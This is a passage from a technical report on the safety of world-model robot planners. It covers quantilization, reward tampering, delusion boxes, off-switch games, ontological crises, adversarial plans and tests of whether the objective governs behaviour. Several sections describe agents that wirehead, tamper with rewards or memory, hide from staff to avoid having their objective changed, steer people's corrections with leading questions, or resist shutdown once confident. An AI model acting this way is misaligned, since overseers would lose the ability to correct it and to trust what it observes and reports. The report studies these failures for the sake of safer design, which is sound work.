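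P(a) ≤ P_base(a) / q.

If harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by the harm of each action and adding up gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose the robot has records of 1,000 shifts that people drove, and a shelf fell over in one of them, so the base harm is 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the shifts by crates delivered and copies one of the best 100 at random. If the shift with the fallen shelf is among them, the robot has a 1 in 100 chance of copying it, which equals the bound of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. If that shift ranked first, a maximiser would copy it every time.

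The bound holds for every objective and every kind of harm, so nobody has to define harm or notice the flaw in the objective. Taylor also shows that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves more expected utility. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximising machine if human operators almost never do, because it can make an action at most 1/q times as common. The same limit applies to brilliant plans, so if people would come up with a plan once in a million shifts, a 0.1-quantilizer uses it at most once in 100,000.

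A quantilizer's behaviour depends heavily on its base distribution. If operators drive through the pedestrian zone in one shift out of ten, and those are the shifts with the most crates, a 0.1-quantilizer drives through it every time. *When to use quantilization* bases the method on the assumption that teachers may leave a possible failure out of a reward function but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. According to the post, nobody can assure good performance without such an assumption.

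The bound also fails if the agent quantilizes one step at a time. Suppose an operator takes each of five shortcuts a quarter of the time, and a shelf falls only when someone takes all five in a row. The operator has a 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, chance of making the shelf fall. If the robot quantilizes the whole shift with q = 0.1, its chance is still at most about 0.01. But if it quantilizes each step separately and the shortcuts score best, they fill the best tenth at every step, so the robot takes all five and the shelf falls for certain. Quantilizing five steps separately multiplies the operator's 0.001 by up to 10⁵, which gives a bound of about 100 and so doesn't limit the probability.

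Choosing among whole policies avoids this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, assuming independent costs, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method applies to worlds with a finite number of states, and a JEPA's latent states don't form a finite set.

### Best-of-n sampling

Language-model developers already use a method closely related to the quantilizer, called *best-of-n sampling*. A model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The system can return an answer only if it is among the n samples, so the chance of returning it is at most n times the chance that the model gives it on a single try. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound as a 0.1-quantilizer. With n = 1,000 and a base harm of 0.001, the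 bound is 1, so it provides no guarantee.

A quantilizer picks at random among the good candidates, while best-of-n always takes the highest-scoring one, where the reward model's errors do the most damage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that performance gets worse once n passes a critical value. In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

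They also prove a limit on every method of this kind. Let ε be the typical error of the reward model on the base model's answers, and let C measure how much more likely the ideal answers are under an ideal policy than under the base model. For any selection method there are cases in which it falls short of the ideal reward by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

If the base model gives the ideal answer 4% of the time, C is 1/0.04 = 25. With ε = 0.1, the shortfall can be 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. More samples can't remove this shortfall, which only a more accurate reward model or a base model that gives good answers more often can do. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-n that accepts candidates partly at random and limits how far the result departs from the base model. This method's performance doesn't degrade as n grows.

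Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend the simpler method. They show that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal when judged by win rate, the share of comparisons in which people would prefer its answer. The two results differ because they use different measures. Win rate may be the right measure for a chatbot, since reward models learn from comparisons, but it is a poor one for safety, because a method that gives a slightly better answer 99 times and a disastrous one once still wins 99% of its comparisons.

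### What each design could supply

Taken together, these methods need a baseline forecast, auxiliary values, a base distribution and a way to rank samples.

| | World-model planner | Brain-like agent | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | World model with an action of zero | Scores for the thought of doing nothing | World model with an action of zero |
| Auxiliary values | Extra critics, once trained | Short-range predictors | Proofs that listed states stay reachable |
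| Base distribution | A separate policy that imitates people | None that stays fixed | None, but it can bound the harm of one |
| Ranking of samples | The written cost | The critic | None, only pass or fail |

A planner could take its auxiliary goals from its own latent state, as the SafeLife agents took theirs from an encoder. Random goals don't need inputs with known meanings, so this penalty avoids the readout problem that makes guardrails hard to write. It still can't detect a broken vase if the encoder discards information about vases. For relative reachability, the encoder that Destrade and colleagues trained is a promising start, because its distances approximate how hard it is to get from one state to another. Those distances would have to depend on direction, since a broken vase can't be restored. The penalty also has to cover every step of a plan. V-JEPA 2-AC scores only the final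 predicted state, so a plan that rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt would be counted as having no impact.

Quantilizing fits such a planner less well. V-JEPA 2-AC keeps sampling around its best candidates, so the final ones don't come from a distribution that people trust. Designers could replace this search with samples from a policy that imitates human operators, rank them by the written objective and pick at random from the best tenth (picking the top one would be best-of-n). But a planner that searches again after each movement makes a separate choice at every step, so the factors in the bound multiply, as they did with the five shortcuts. To avoid this, the robot would have to commit to a whole plan, which would make it slower to react when someone steps into its path.

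In a brain-like agent, the written code could compare the predictors' outputs for a proposed thought with their outputs for doing nothing, much as Overman and Bayati compare their overseers' scores, and penalise the difference. If the predictors are short-range, the penalty would miss slower effects. The agent's proposed thoughts might serve as the base distribution for quantilizing, but learning keeps shifting them towards whatever the drives reward. The designers could freeze an early copy, but then the agent's proposals would never improve.

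A verifier can treat impact as a limit in the specification. To show that the robot can still reach a listed state after a plan, the verifier needs to find only one route to that state, which is easier than proving the best attainable value of a goal. Someone still has to list the states that matter. Nayebi's caution head would need the same kind of measure, in a form the agent can score.

A verifier could also strengthen a quantilizer's safety guarantee. If it proves that the operators' own habits cause harm in at most one in a million shifts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses all of a shift's actions at once causes harm in at most one in 10,000 shifts, whatever its objective. The designers could then change the objective without a new proof. They would need either a model of the operators accurate enough to support the first proof or records of several million shifts to estimate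 the rate directly.

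## Protecting the objective from tampering and from its own errors

Limits on impact or optimisation help only while the robot still runs the objective its designers wrote. A capable robot can interfere with the computer that stores the objective, the cameras that supply its inputs and the staff who revise it. Whether it has a reason to do so depends mostly on which quantity it is trying to increase.

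### The delusion box

Suppose a program in the warehouse counts crates and sends the total to the robot as its reward. A robot that maximises the number it will receive can deliver crates, or it can rewrite the program to send 1,000 whatever happens. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analyse agents that can take such shortcuts. Each agent has a *delusion box*, a filter between the world and its sensors that it can program itself. It then observes

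o = d(oₑ),

where oₑ is the signal from the world and d is the filter.

If rewards range from 0 to 1, a reward-seeking agent will program the filter to show a reward of 1 at every step. The agent may doubt at first that such a filter exists, but it will start using the filter no later than when it believes the probability that the filter exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects from honest work. If r̄ = 0.8, that threshold is about 83%.

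An agent whose goal refers only to its observations fakes the observations that satisfy the goal. An agent that earns utility by predicting its inputs feeds itself something easy to predict. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constantly using the filter that alters its observations, because it learns little about the world from a signal it wrote itself. This doesn't help a designer who wants an agent to do a different task, such as delivering crates.

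Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can alter the agent's program. In a simplified case, the best behaviour for a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. A robot with a constant perfect score could lose that score if its code were changed, so it would have a reason to stop staff from repairing it. Most of these claims rest on informal arguments, not full proofs.

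### Scoring the future with the present objective

A planner can instead apply the objective it holds now to the states that its world model predicts. It would evaluate a plan to rewrite the crate counter like this:

1. The plan changes the counter so that every state scores 1,000.
2. The world model predicts that the robot, once it runs the new counter, has no reason to carry crates and stays parked.
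3. The planner scores that future with the present counter, which finds no delivered crates and returns 0.
4. A normal shift scores 10, so the planner leaves the counter alone.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Let θ_t stand for the settings of the reward function at time t. An ordinary reward-seeking agent at time k maximises Σ R(s_t; θ_t), so it can gain by changing later settings. An agent that scores future states with its present objective maximises Σ R(s_t; θ_k), and no future action can change θ_k.

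*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves a related result for agents that can replace their whole decision rule. An agent that switches rules only for a strict improvement will never switch, because its current rule already picks the actions that score best by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program.

Protecting an objective is useful only if the objective is right. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small gridworld in which the designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The table gives the best behaviour for each kind of agent.

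| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both payments to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present objective and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present objective and ignores later changes to it | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The last two agents differ in how they predict their own future actions. Suppose staff intend to change the warehouse robot's objective at noon, from delivering crates to sweeping. The robot could hide from them, but it would then deliver one crate fewer than in a normal day. A robot that takes the coming change into account expects to deliver 5 crates if it allows the change and 9 if it hides, so it hides. A robot that ignores the coming change plans as if it would deliver crates all day. It expects to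 deliver 10 if it carries on as normal and 9 if it hides, so it carries on, and the staff change its objective at noon. Holtman's planner works like the second robot, because it scores every future step with the current function, whatever people enter later.

Everitt and colleagues state the conditions under which the agent that ignores changes has no reason to influence its reward function. The function must score states of the world, not its own contents. It must also be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The bribe that Holtman's factory agent accepted exploits the same weakness. An agent that plans for changes has a further motive to influence the function if the user's reaction to an edit would reveal something useful.

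Which agent is better depends on the purpose, since one protects its objective against accidents and the other lets people correct it. A planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC uses a single function to score a whole sequence of actions as if the sequence will be carried out, so by default it doesn't account for future edits to its objective. Its designers could unknowingly remove this property by training the world model on recordings of earlier edits, just as recordings of real button presses could undo Holtman's planning world.

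### False observations and corrupted records

Scoring with the present objective protects the function but not its inputs. V-JEPA 2-AC plans towards a photograph of the goal, so if its arm could hold a print of that photograph in front of the camera, it would score almost perfectly without moving the cup. The planner would choose to do this if its world model predicted the effect. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the problem as r = d_s(ř), where r is the reward the agent observes, ř is the true utility of the state s, and d_s is the distortion in that state. Even a perfect utility function doesn't help if the agent maximises r and can choose d_s.

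Hibbard proposes to compute utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then applies the utility function to the state of that model. In one of his examples, a switch that the agent can observe directly keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns a point whenever it guesses the next position. With honest observations it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages

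(3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 points per step.

The agent could also overwrite its own observations, but it would then lose track of the switch and score 0.5 on average. It keeps observing the world because accurate information helps it score higher.

Hibbard shows this for two small examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The incentive also depends on some randomness in the world, because in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations. The designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing that the agent learns. For instance, they might give a name and photographs of a person whose health matters. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that an agent with a poor model has simpler problems than delusion, such as mistaking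 a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and colleagues add that the code that computes the reward must read the agent's inferred state correctly. Otherwise, the agent can score well by entering states that the code misreads. Their analysis also bears on where to put the cameras. If the robot and its cost function share a camera, covering the lens blinds the robot too, which discourages tampering. A separate camera for the cost function removes that deterrent, although it might look safer.

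The robot's memory is also open to tampering. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. In LeCun's design, the memory stores past states with their costs, and the critic learns from those records. Altering the records can therefore change how the critic ranks plans, even if the cost function stays the same. Designers could catch false costs by recomputing them from the stored states before each round of training, but this would not reveal whether the states themselves were false.

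### Steering the people who revise the objective

If people can correct an objective, the robot may be able to influence what they correct it to. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should hold many candidate utility functions and learn which to trust. As a forum discussion, *value learners and wireheading*, describes his proposal, the agent has rules for updating its distribution over these functions from its history of interaction. The value of a history h is then

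V(h) = Σ P(U | h) · U(h), summed over the candidate functions U.

The agent has no reward signal to seize, but its own actions are part of h. Suppose the agent is a robot that thinks staff are equally likely to want crates or clean aisles. Delivering crates earns it 10 points if they want crates, and sweeping earns it 4 if they want clean aisles. The robot can ask a neutral question, which staff answer honestly, or a leading question, which everyone answers with "crates".

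| Question | Value if the robot takes every answer at face value | Value if it allows for how it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | ½ · 10 + ½ · 4 = 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 10 | ½ · 10 = 5 |

A robot that uses the naive updating rule benefits from dictating people's answers. Under the better rule, it learns nothing from a forced answer, so it prefers to ask fairly. Everitt and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

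They describe two ways to build one. In direct learning, the agent treats people's preferences as a fixed fact about the world and everything people do as evidence of them. In the other method, the agent estimates what people would have told it if it had followed some harmless default policy, and optimises that hypothetical objective. This second agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default policy. Both methods also leave the agent with a motive to gather information, which is mostly welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

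### When the terms of the objective change

An objective can also change while its code and its inputs stay intact. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces the model in which its designers defined its goal. If the goal refers to the movement of atoms and the agent adopts quantum physics, the new model may contain no atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

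He proposes translating between the models. The old utility function U is defined on states of the old model, so he looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and uses U(φ(s)) as the new utility. He also uses a second map from old states to new ones, and searches for the pair of maps with which each model best predicts the other's state changes and observations.

He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four cells, then learns it has five. The best map matched both ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, so the goal was still the right end. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would have counted as about half a success.

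de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't computationally tractable for large models. Its success in the corridor also owes something to the goal, since the agent can see when it stands at an end but cannot tell the middle cells apart by sight.

The same problem arises in a more ordinary form with a learned latent state, because retraining the encoder can rearrange the numbers in that state. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that gives high reward when the first number is large would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, even though the world had not changed.

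*AdaJEPA* shows how far this problem reaches in a current system. After each short block of actions, the planner compares the new camera image with its prediction, adjusts the world model by one step of gradient descent and plans again. By default, this changes only some of the parts:

| Part | While the robot runs |
|---|---|
| Visual encoder, last stage | Adjusted slightly after each block of actions |
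| Predictor, last block | Adjusted at a learning rate 50 times higher |
| Other layers of both, and the action encoder | Frozen |
| Cost formula: squared distance to the encoded goal | Fixed |

Each task starts again from the original model, and most of the tests allowed at most 20 rounds of planning, so the changes can't build up for long. With one of the two planners tested, the method raised success in mazes with unfamiliar layouts from 53.3% to 66.0% and nearly doubled success on objects of unfamiliar shape.

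These tests did not include a guardrail cost, but they suggest how one might perform. A decoder trained to turn the original latent states back into pictures still produced recognisable scenes after the updates. A frozen readout of distance might also still work after such small changes. However, the decoder often drew an unfamiliar object as a similar familiar one, and a red block as the grey block from the training data. This may be due more to the decoder's limited training than to the updates. A guardrail readout trained on ordinary scenes could make the same mistake about an unusual person.

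The task goal is easier to update than a trained readout because it is an image, which designers can pass through the updated encoder to get a new target latent state. To update a readout, they would have to keep a set of labelled images and refit it after each encoder update. Designers could also freeze the encoder and let only the predictor learn, so that the same image always produces the same latent state. When the researchers tested this variant, it worked about as well as the default on new shapes but helped less with visual changes and new mazes.

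### A robot that is unsure what people want

None of these protections helps if the designers wrote the wrong objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues therefore proposed in 2016 that a robot should not treat any written objective as final. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the function that determines it. The robot learns about the function from the human's actions. Everitt and colleagues class this as direct learning.

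The *off-switch game*, from the same group, shows how uncertainty can make a robot accept shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide whether it may act. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0.

- Acting is worth 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm.

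The robot waits because waiting has a 4-point advantage, which comes entirely from the chance that the human knows something the robot doesn't. This gives the robot its own reason to keep the switch working, which the compensating term in utility indifference doesn't provide.

The group applied the same idea to written reward functions in 2017. In *inverse reward design*, the robot treats the reward function that its designers wrote as evidence about what they wanted. It assumes that they chose the function because it produced good behaviour in the settings they had in mind. If w̃ is the written function and w a candidate for the true one, then

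P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · value, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in those settings),

where β measures how carefully the designers chose. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each w.

The experiment used a gridworld called Lavaland. The designers wrote a reward function for maps with grass, dirt and a target, and the test maps also contained lava. The robot often drove across the lava when it followed the written function literally. It crossed the lava much less often when it used inverse reward design, including in a harder version where it had to recognise terrain from noisy measurements.

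The robot needed caution as well as uncertainty to avoid the lava. Suppose each ordinary square subtracts 1 point, the short route has 8 ordinary squares and 2 of lava, and the detour has 14 ordinary squares. The written function doesn't cover lava, so the true value of a lava square might be anything from −10 to +10. If lava averages 0, the short route scores −8 and beats the detour's −14. The robot in the experiment instead compared routes by their worst plausible reward. By that standard the short route scores −8 − 20 = −28 and the detour still scores −14, so the robot takes the detour. It would avoid a harmless new carpet for the same reason, and a warehouse robot might refuse to move whenever someone repainted the floor.

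### When the robot stops deferring

The robot waits in the off-switch game only because it is uncertain. If it becomes sure that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and deferring gains nothing. Real people also make mistakes. Let p, at least one half, be the probability that the action is good, and e the probability that the human gives the wrong answer in either case. Waiting then beats acting by

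10 · (1 − p − e) points.

So the robot defers only while the human's error rate is below the robot's own chance of being wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Gain from waiting, perfect human | Gain from waiting, human wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.5 |

Once the robot has learned all it expects to learn from people, it gains nothing more by deferring to them, and it would resist a shutdown that lowered its score. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

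Defenders of the approach can answer that a robot that has learned the right objective no longer needs supervision. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot can serve an error-prone person better by sometimes ignoring an order. But the robot may be confident about the wrong objective. If its only candidate objectives are "crates only" and "crates and clean aisles", and staff care most about close passes, more evidence will make it surer of whichever wrong candidate fits the evidence better. Ryan Carey constructed examples in which errors in the robot's model lead it to ignore a shutdown command.

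Using a wider set of candidates helps, and so does assuming that people's wishes keep changing, since the robot then always has something left to learn. Neither protects against a mistake in the rule that connects behaviour to preferences. Everitt and colleagues note that the robot cannot learn this rule from data within its model, because it never observes the true reward, so the designers have to supply it. A standard version of the rule, which assumes that people behave roughly rationally, gives wrong results if the robot has manipulated the person.

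In their own answer, the robot learns about preferences as before but ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process, just as the diamond collector ignored edits to its reward function. If learning goes wrong, staff can replace the process with one that always returns a fixed objective. This seems the most useful of the replies to someone building a system, because it works even after the robot has become certain of something false. Staff still have to notice the error and be able to reach the robot, and the function and the learning process must stay private in the sense above.

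### Where each remedy could run

| Remedy | World-model planner | Brain-like agent | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring with the present objective | Built in for predicted states | Not for longer plans, which depend on the critic | Doesn't apply, but a rule can forbid plans that reach the objective's files |
| Protection from false observations | A cost on the inferred state, through a reliable readout | Weak, since the basic drives read sensors directly | A rule that sensors stay unobstructed |
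| Stable meanings | A frozen encoder, or readouts refitted after each update | Repeated checks on which concepts the drives respond to | New certificates after each change to the world model |
| Uncertainty about the objective | Several cost functions that score every plan | Several critics, one for each candidate | Plans that satisfy every candidate specification |

The planner is well suited to scoring plans with its present objective, but its critic needs separate protection. If the robot accidentally covers its camera and the cost module then records a low cost, the critic learns to rate covered cameras favourably. The planner will then try to cover the camera, even though its written cost hasn't changed. A brain-like agent faces this risk in most of what it does, because its critic learns from the reward it receives. As Turner argues, an agent that has never tampered with its reward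 may have no desire to, but a single accidental success would start to teach it that desire.

A verifier can check plans against several candidate specifications more easily than a planner can average several cost functions. It doesn't need a common unit for crates and clean aisles, since each plan only has to pass every test. But adding specifications reduces the number of plans that pass.

LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, which would also prevent people from correcting it. Immutability protects the cost from the robot's learning and from deliberate tampering, provided the encoder beneath it also stays fixed. But if the rock collector's first objective had been immutable, the user could not have corrected it, and the rock collector would have collected rocks for as long as it ran. Nor could anyone correct errors in the cost that a planner's search finds only after deployment.

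Designers can put the cost where neither learning nor the robot's actions can change it, and let staff replace it with a signed update, similar to the signed messages from Holtman's remote centre. The planner should leave possible future updates out of its calculations, so that it has no direct incentive to block one. LeCun's paper proposes protecting the cost from changes by the robot but doesn't describe how staff could update it, and a designer who adds an update method has to decide who may use it.

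## Testing whether the written objective governs behaviour

After staff install a new objective with a signed update, they still need to check whether the robot acts on it. They can read the objective in a file, but the robot's behaviour also depends on the world model's predictions, the search, and any critic or trained policy. Four tests help separate these influences. Designers should run them in a simulator first, because some are meant to provoke unsafe plans.

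| Test | What counts as failure | What the failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the written objective | Behaviour stays the same, or changes only after more training | A distilled policy, or a critic that still holds the old values |
| 2. Give the planner more search | Predicted cost keeps falling while actual cost rises | Errors in the world model or in a learned part of the cost |
| 3. Remove or freeze the critic, then the actor | Choices change in a way that the written cost doesn't justify | The critic or actor in question |
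| 4. Repeat the tests in unfamiliar situations | The robot competently pursues something else | A learned part that tracks something that merely accompanied the objective in training |

### Changing the objective

Before changing the objective, the designers should write down what the robot ought to do under the new one. The warehouse robot can deliver 10 crates by the short aisle, with one close pass, or 8 by the long aisle, with none. If the objective subtracts w crates for a close pass, the short aisle scores 10 − w, so the robot should switch to the long aisle once w exceeds 2. If the designers raise w in small steps and the robot switches only at 4, something outside the written objective is biasing it toward the short aisle by the equivalent of two crates.

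Doubling every term in the written objective is a useful control because it leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. If the robot's choices change anyway, something else in the system has a fixed scale, such as a critic trained on the original objective.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, ran a demanding version of this test on agents that learn their rewards from experience. An agent trains in a world with two exits, one worth 4 points and the other 2. The experimenters then lower the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agent train only in a small zone around it. Nobody tells the agent about the change, as *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) notes. An agent that plans with its model should then head for the second exit from almost everywhere, including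 places it hasn't revisited.

Three simple planning agents learned the original task equally well, but only one changed its route. Another failed because it updated its value estimates only for the state it was in. The third used a model that predicted two steps ahead from the first action alone, so its predictions were based on the old policy choosing the second action. Both failing agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. They did worse than an agent with no model, which kept walking to the exit that was now worth 1.

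Two well-known deep-learning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly in a version with a simulated robot arm and camera images. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) had earlier found that MuZero, which excels at Atari games, fell far short of ideal behaviour on a simple driving task. So the label "model-based" is little evidence that an agent will respond properly to a new objective.

These agents had to discover the new reward. Designers can edit a planner's written cost directly, so the results don't show that such a planner would ignore an edit. The results do apply to the planner's critic, which learns from experience. If the robot responds to the edit near the loading bay but not on routes that lead there, the critic is the likely cause.

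### Why a longer search finds more errors

A plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the system underestimates its cost. A longer search finds more plans of both kinds.

Suppose 5% of candidate plans are unsafe but score well on the task, and the guardrail misses one unsafe plan in 1,000. The chance that any given candidate is both unsafe and missed is

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

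If the planner draws n candidates independently, the chance that at least one of them is a missed unsafe plan is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one missed unsafe plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% |

If the unsafe plans score better on the task than the safe ones, the planner picks an unsafe plan whenever it finds one that the guardrail has missed. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates 8,000 candidates for each action. In a search of that size, the chance of picking an unsafe plan would be 33% per action and about 98% over ten actions. To keep the chance near 5% in a search of 100,000 candidates, the guardrail could miss only about one unsafe plan in 100,000.

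Real searches, including V-JEPA 2-AC's, don't draw plans independently. Once a missed plan is among the best candidates, the next round contains more plans like it. A quantilizer would weaken this effect.

Even harmless errors create a gap between predicted and actual cost. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the prediction errors follow a normal distribution. The best-looking of 1,000 plans will then seem about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is, and the best-looking of 100,000 about 4.4. Testers should therefore expect some gap. It is more serious if actual cost rises as the planner searches more plans, because the extra search is then making the chosen plan worse.

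Penalising plans whose predictions are uncertain helps only if the system estimates its uncertainty reliably. Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety cites COMBO, a study that found cases where explicit uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to guide planning.

### Plans that fool the world model

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect on planners much like V-JEPA 2-AC. An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a network give a confident wrong answer, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that a classifier labels as a cat. They call a plan adversarial if the world model wrongly predicts that it will reach the goal.

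In one task, Wall, an agent has to reach a goal in another room by going through a door. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, samples new ones around them and repeats this for 30 rounds. The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The planner had often found a working plan and then replaced it with one that had a lower predicted cost but failed.

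The predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from working ones, scoring 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Keeping every action within the range of the training data raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it on Cube, where most bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

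Their remedy, the *round-trip check*, compares a plan with its own predicted states. These world models predict one state for every block of five actions. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. If the plan's actions add up to 10 but the predicted states fit a sum of 6, the mismatch is 4. The planner then minimises

predicted cost + λ · average squared mismatch,

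where λ is a weight that adjusts to the spread of costs in each round. The check uses the sum because many different blocks of five actions connect the same two states.

The *adversarial rate* in the table is the share of problems that the planner solved in some round but failed with its final plan. CEM is the search described above, and MPPI is another sampling method.

| World model and task | Search | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
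|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations. Seven had adversarial rates of 14% or more, and the check raised success in all seven. Where the rate was 8% or less, the check brought no significant gain, and success sometimes fell. Designers should therefore measure the rate before adding the check, and Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first measurement.

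These figures are for a single search whose plan the agent carries out to the end. Replanning hides much of the problem. On Wall, the standard protocol stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again, and CEM then reached 88% without the check and 89% with it. That is reassuring when a failed attempt only wastes time, but replanning can't undo the harm if a robot hits someone while carrying out its first plan.

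None of these cost functions included a guardrail, so the experiments show only that search exploits errors about reaching a goal. The round-trip check can also miss errors that matter for safety. If the world model leaves a person out of its predicted states, the robot's movements in those states can still match its actions perfectly, so the plan passes.

### A wrong prediction or a missing objective

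When a plan does harm, the designers need to know whether the system predicted the harm badly or the objective left it out. Wang and colleagues insist on this distinction and assign a failure to the earliest point where something relevant to safety went wrong. Designers can apply this rule by recording the states that occurred and evaluating the written objective on them as well as on the predicted states.

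| Cost of the predicted states | Cost of the recorded states | People's judgement | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Harmful | The world model mispredicted the outcome |
| Low | Low | Harmful | The objective omits the hazard, or its detector missed it |
| High | High | Harmful | A task gain outweighed the penalty, or another part chose the action |
| High | Low | Harmless | The prediction was too pessimistic |

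To separate the two causes in the second row, the designers can measure the hazard independently, for example with a ceiling camera that records how close the robot came to people. They also need a record of the actions the motors carried out, since a good plan can fail if a command arrives late.

The distinction matters because each case needs a different fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the reward used in planning is biased, a better world model can make matters worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently.

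The survey by Wang and colleagues cites several studies of underestimated safety costs. CAP examines how errors in a learned model make the real total cost differ from the estimate. CASE reports that agents trained under explicit constraints can still violate them while learning and exploring. The survey also cites SafeDreamer as evidence that a plan can stay within the cost limit in the system's predictions but exceed it in reality. All three studies took their written costs as given, so they are evidence about wrong predictions, not about how often designers forget a hazard.

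Adversarial plans can also come from errors in the training data, as Tian and colleagues found on Wall. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, CEM's success rose from 39% to 82% without the round-trip check.

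### What the regret bounds promise

Two recent papers give mathematical limits on how much a planner can lose through errors in a JEPA world model. This loss, called *regret*, is how much worse the planner's chosen plan is than the best one available.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, start from a gap in the training data. A recording shows what followed the action that someone took, but a planner has to compare that action with alternatives from the same state. If a forklift driver always brakes at a certain corner, no number of recordings shows what happens if the robot accelerates there. For a planner that minimises squared distance to a goal, they prove that

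regret ≤ 4R · [ (1 + L^H) · ε_rep + max ε_tr(a) ].

ε_rep is an upper bound on the encoder's error in representing the start and the goal, and ε_tr(a) is the error in the predicted outcome of candidate a. H is the number of steps, R is an upper bound on the distance between an outcome and the goal, and L is the largest factor by which one prediction step can magnify a difference between two states. If L is 1.2, the bound multiplies the encoding error by about 7 over ten steps and about 39 over twenty.

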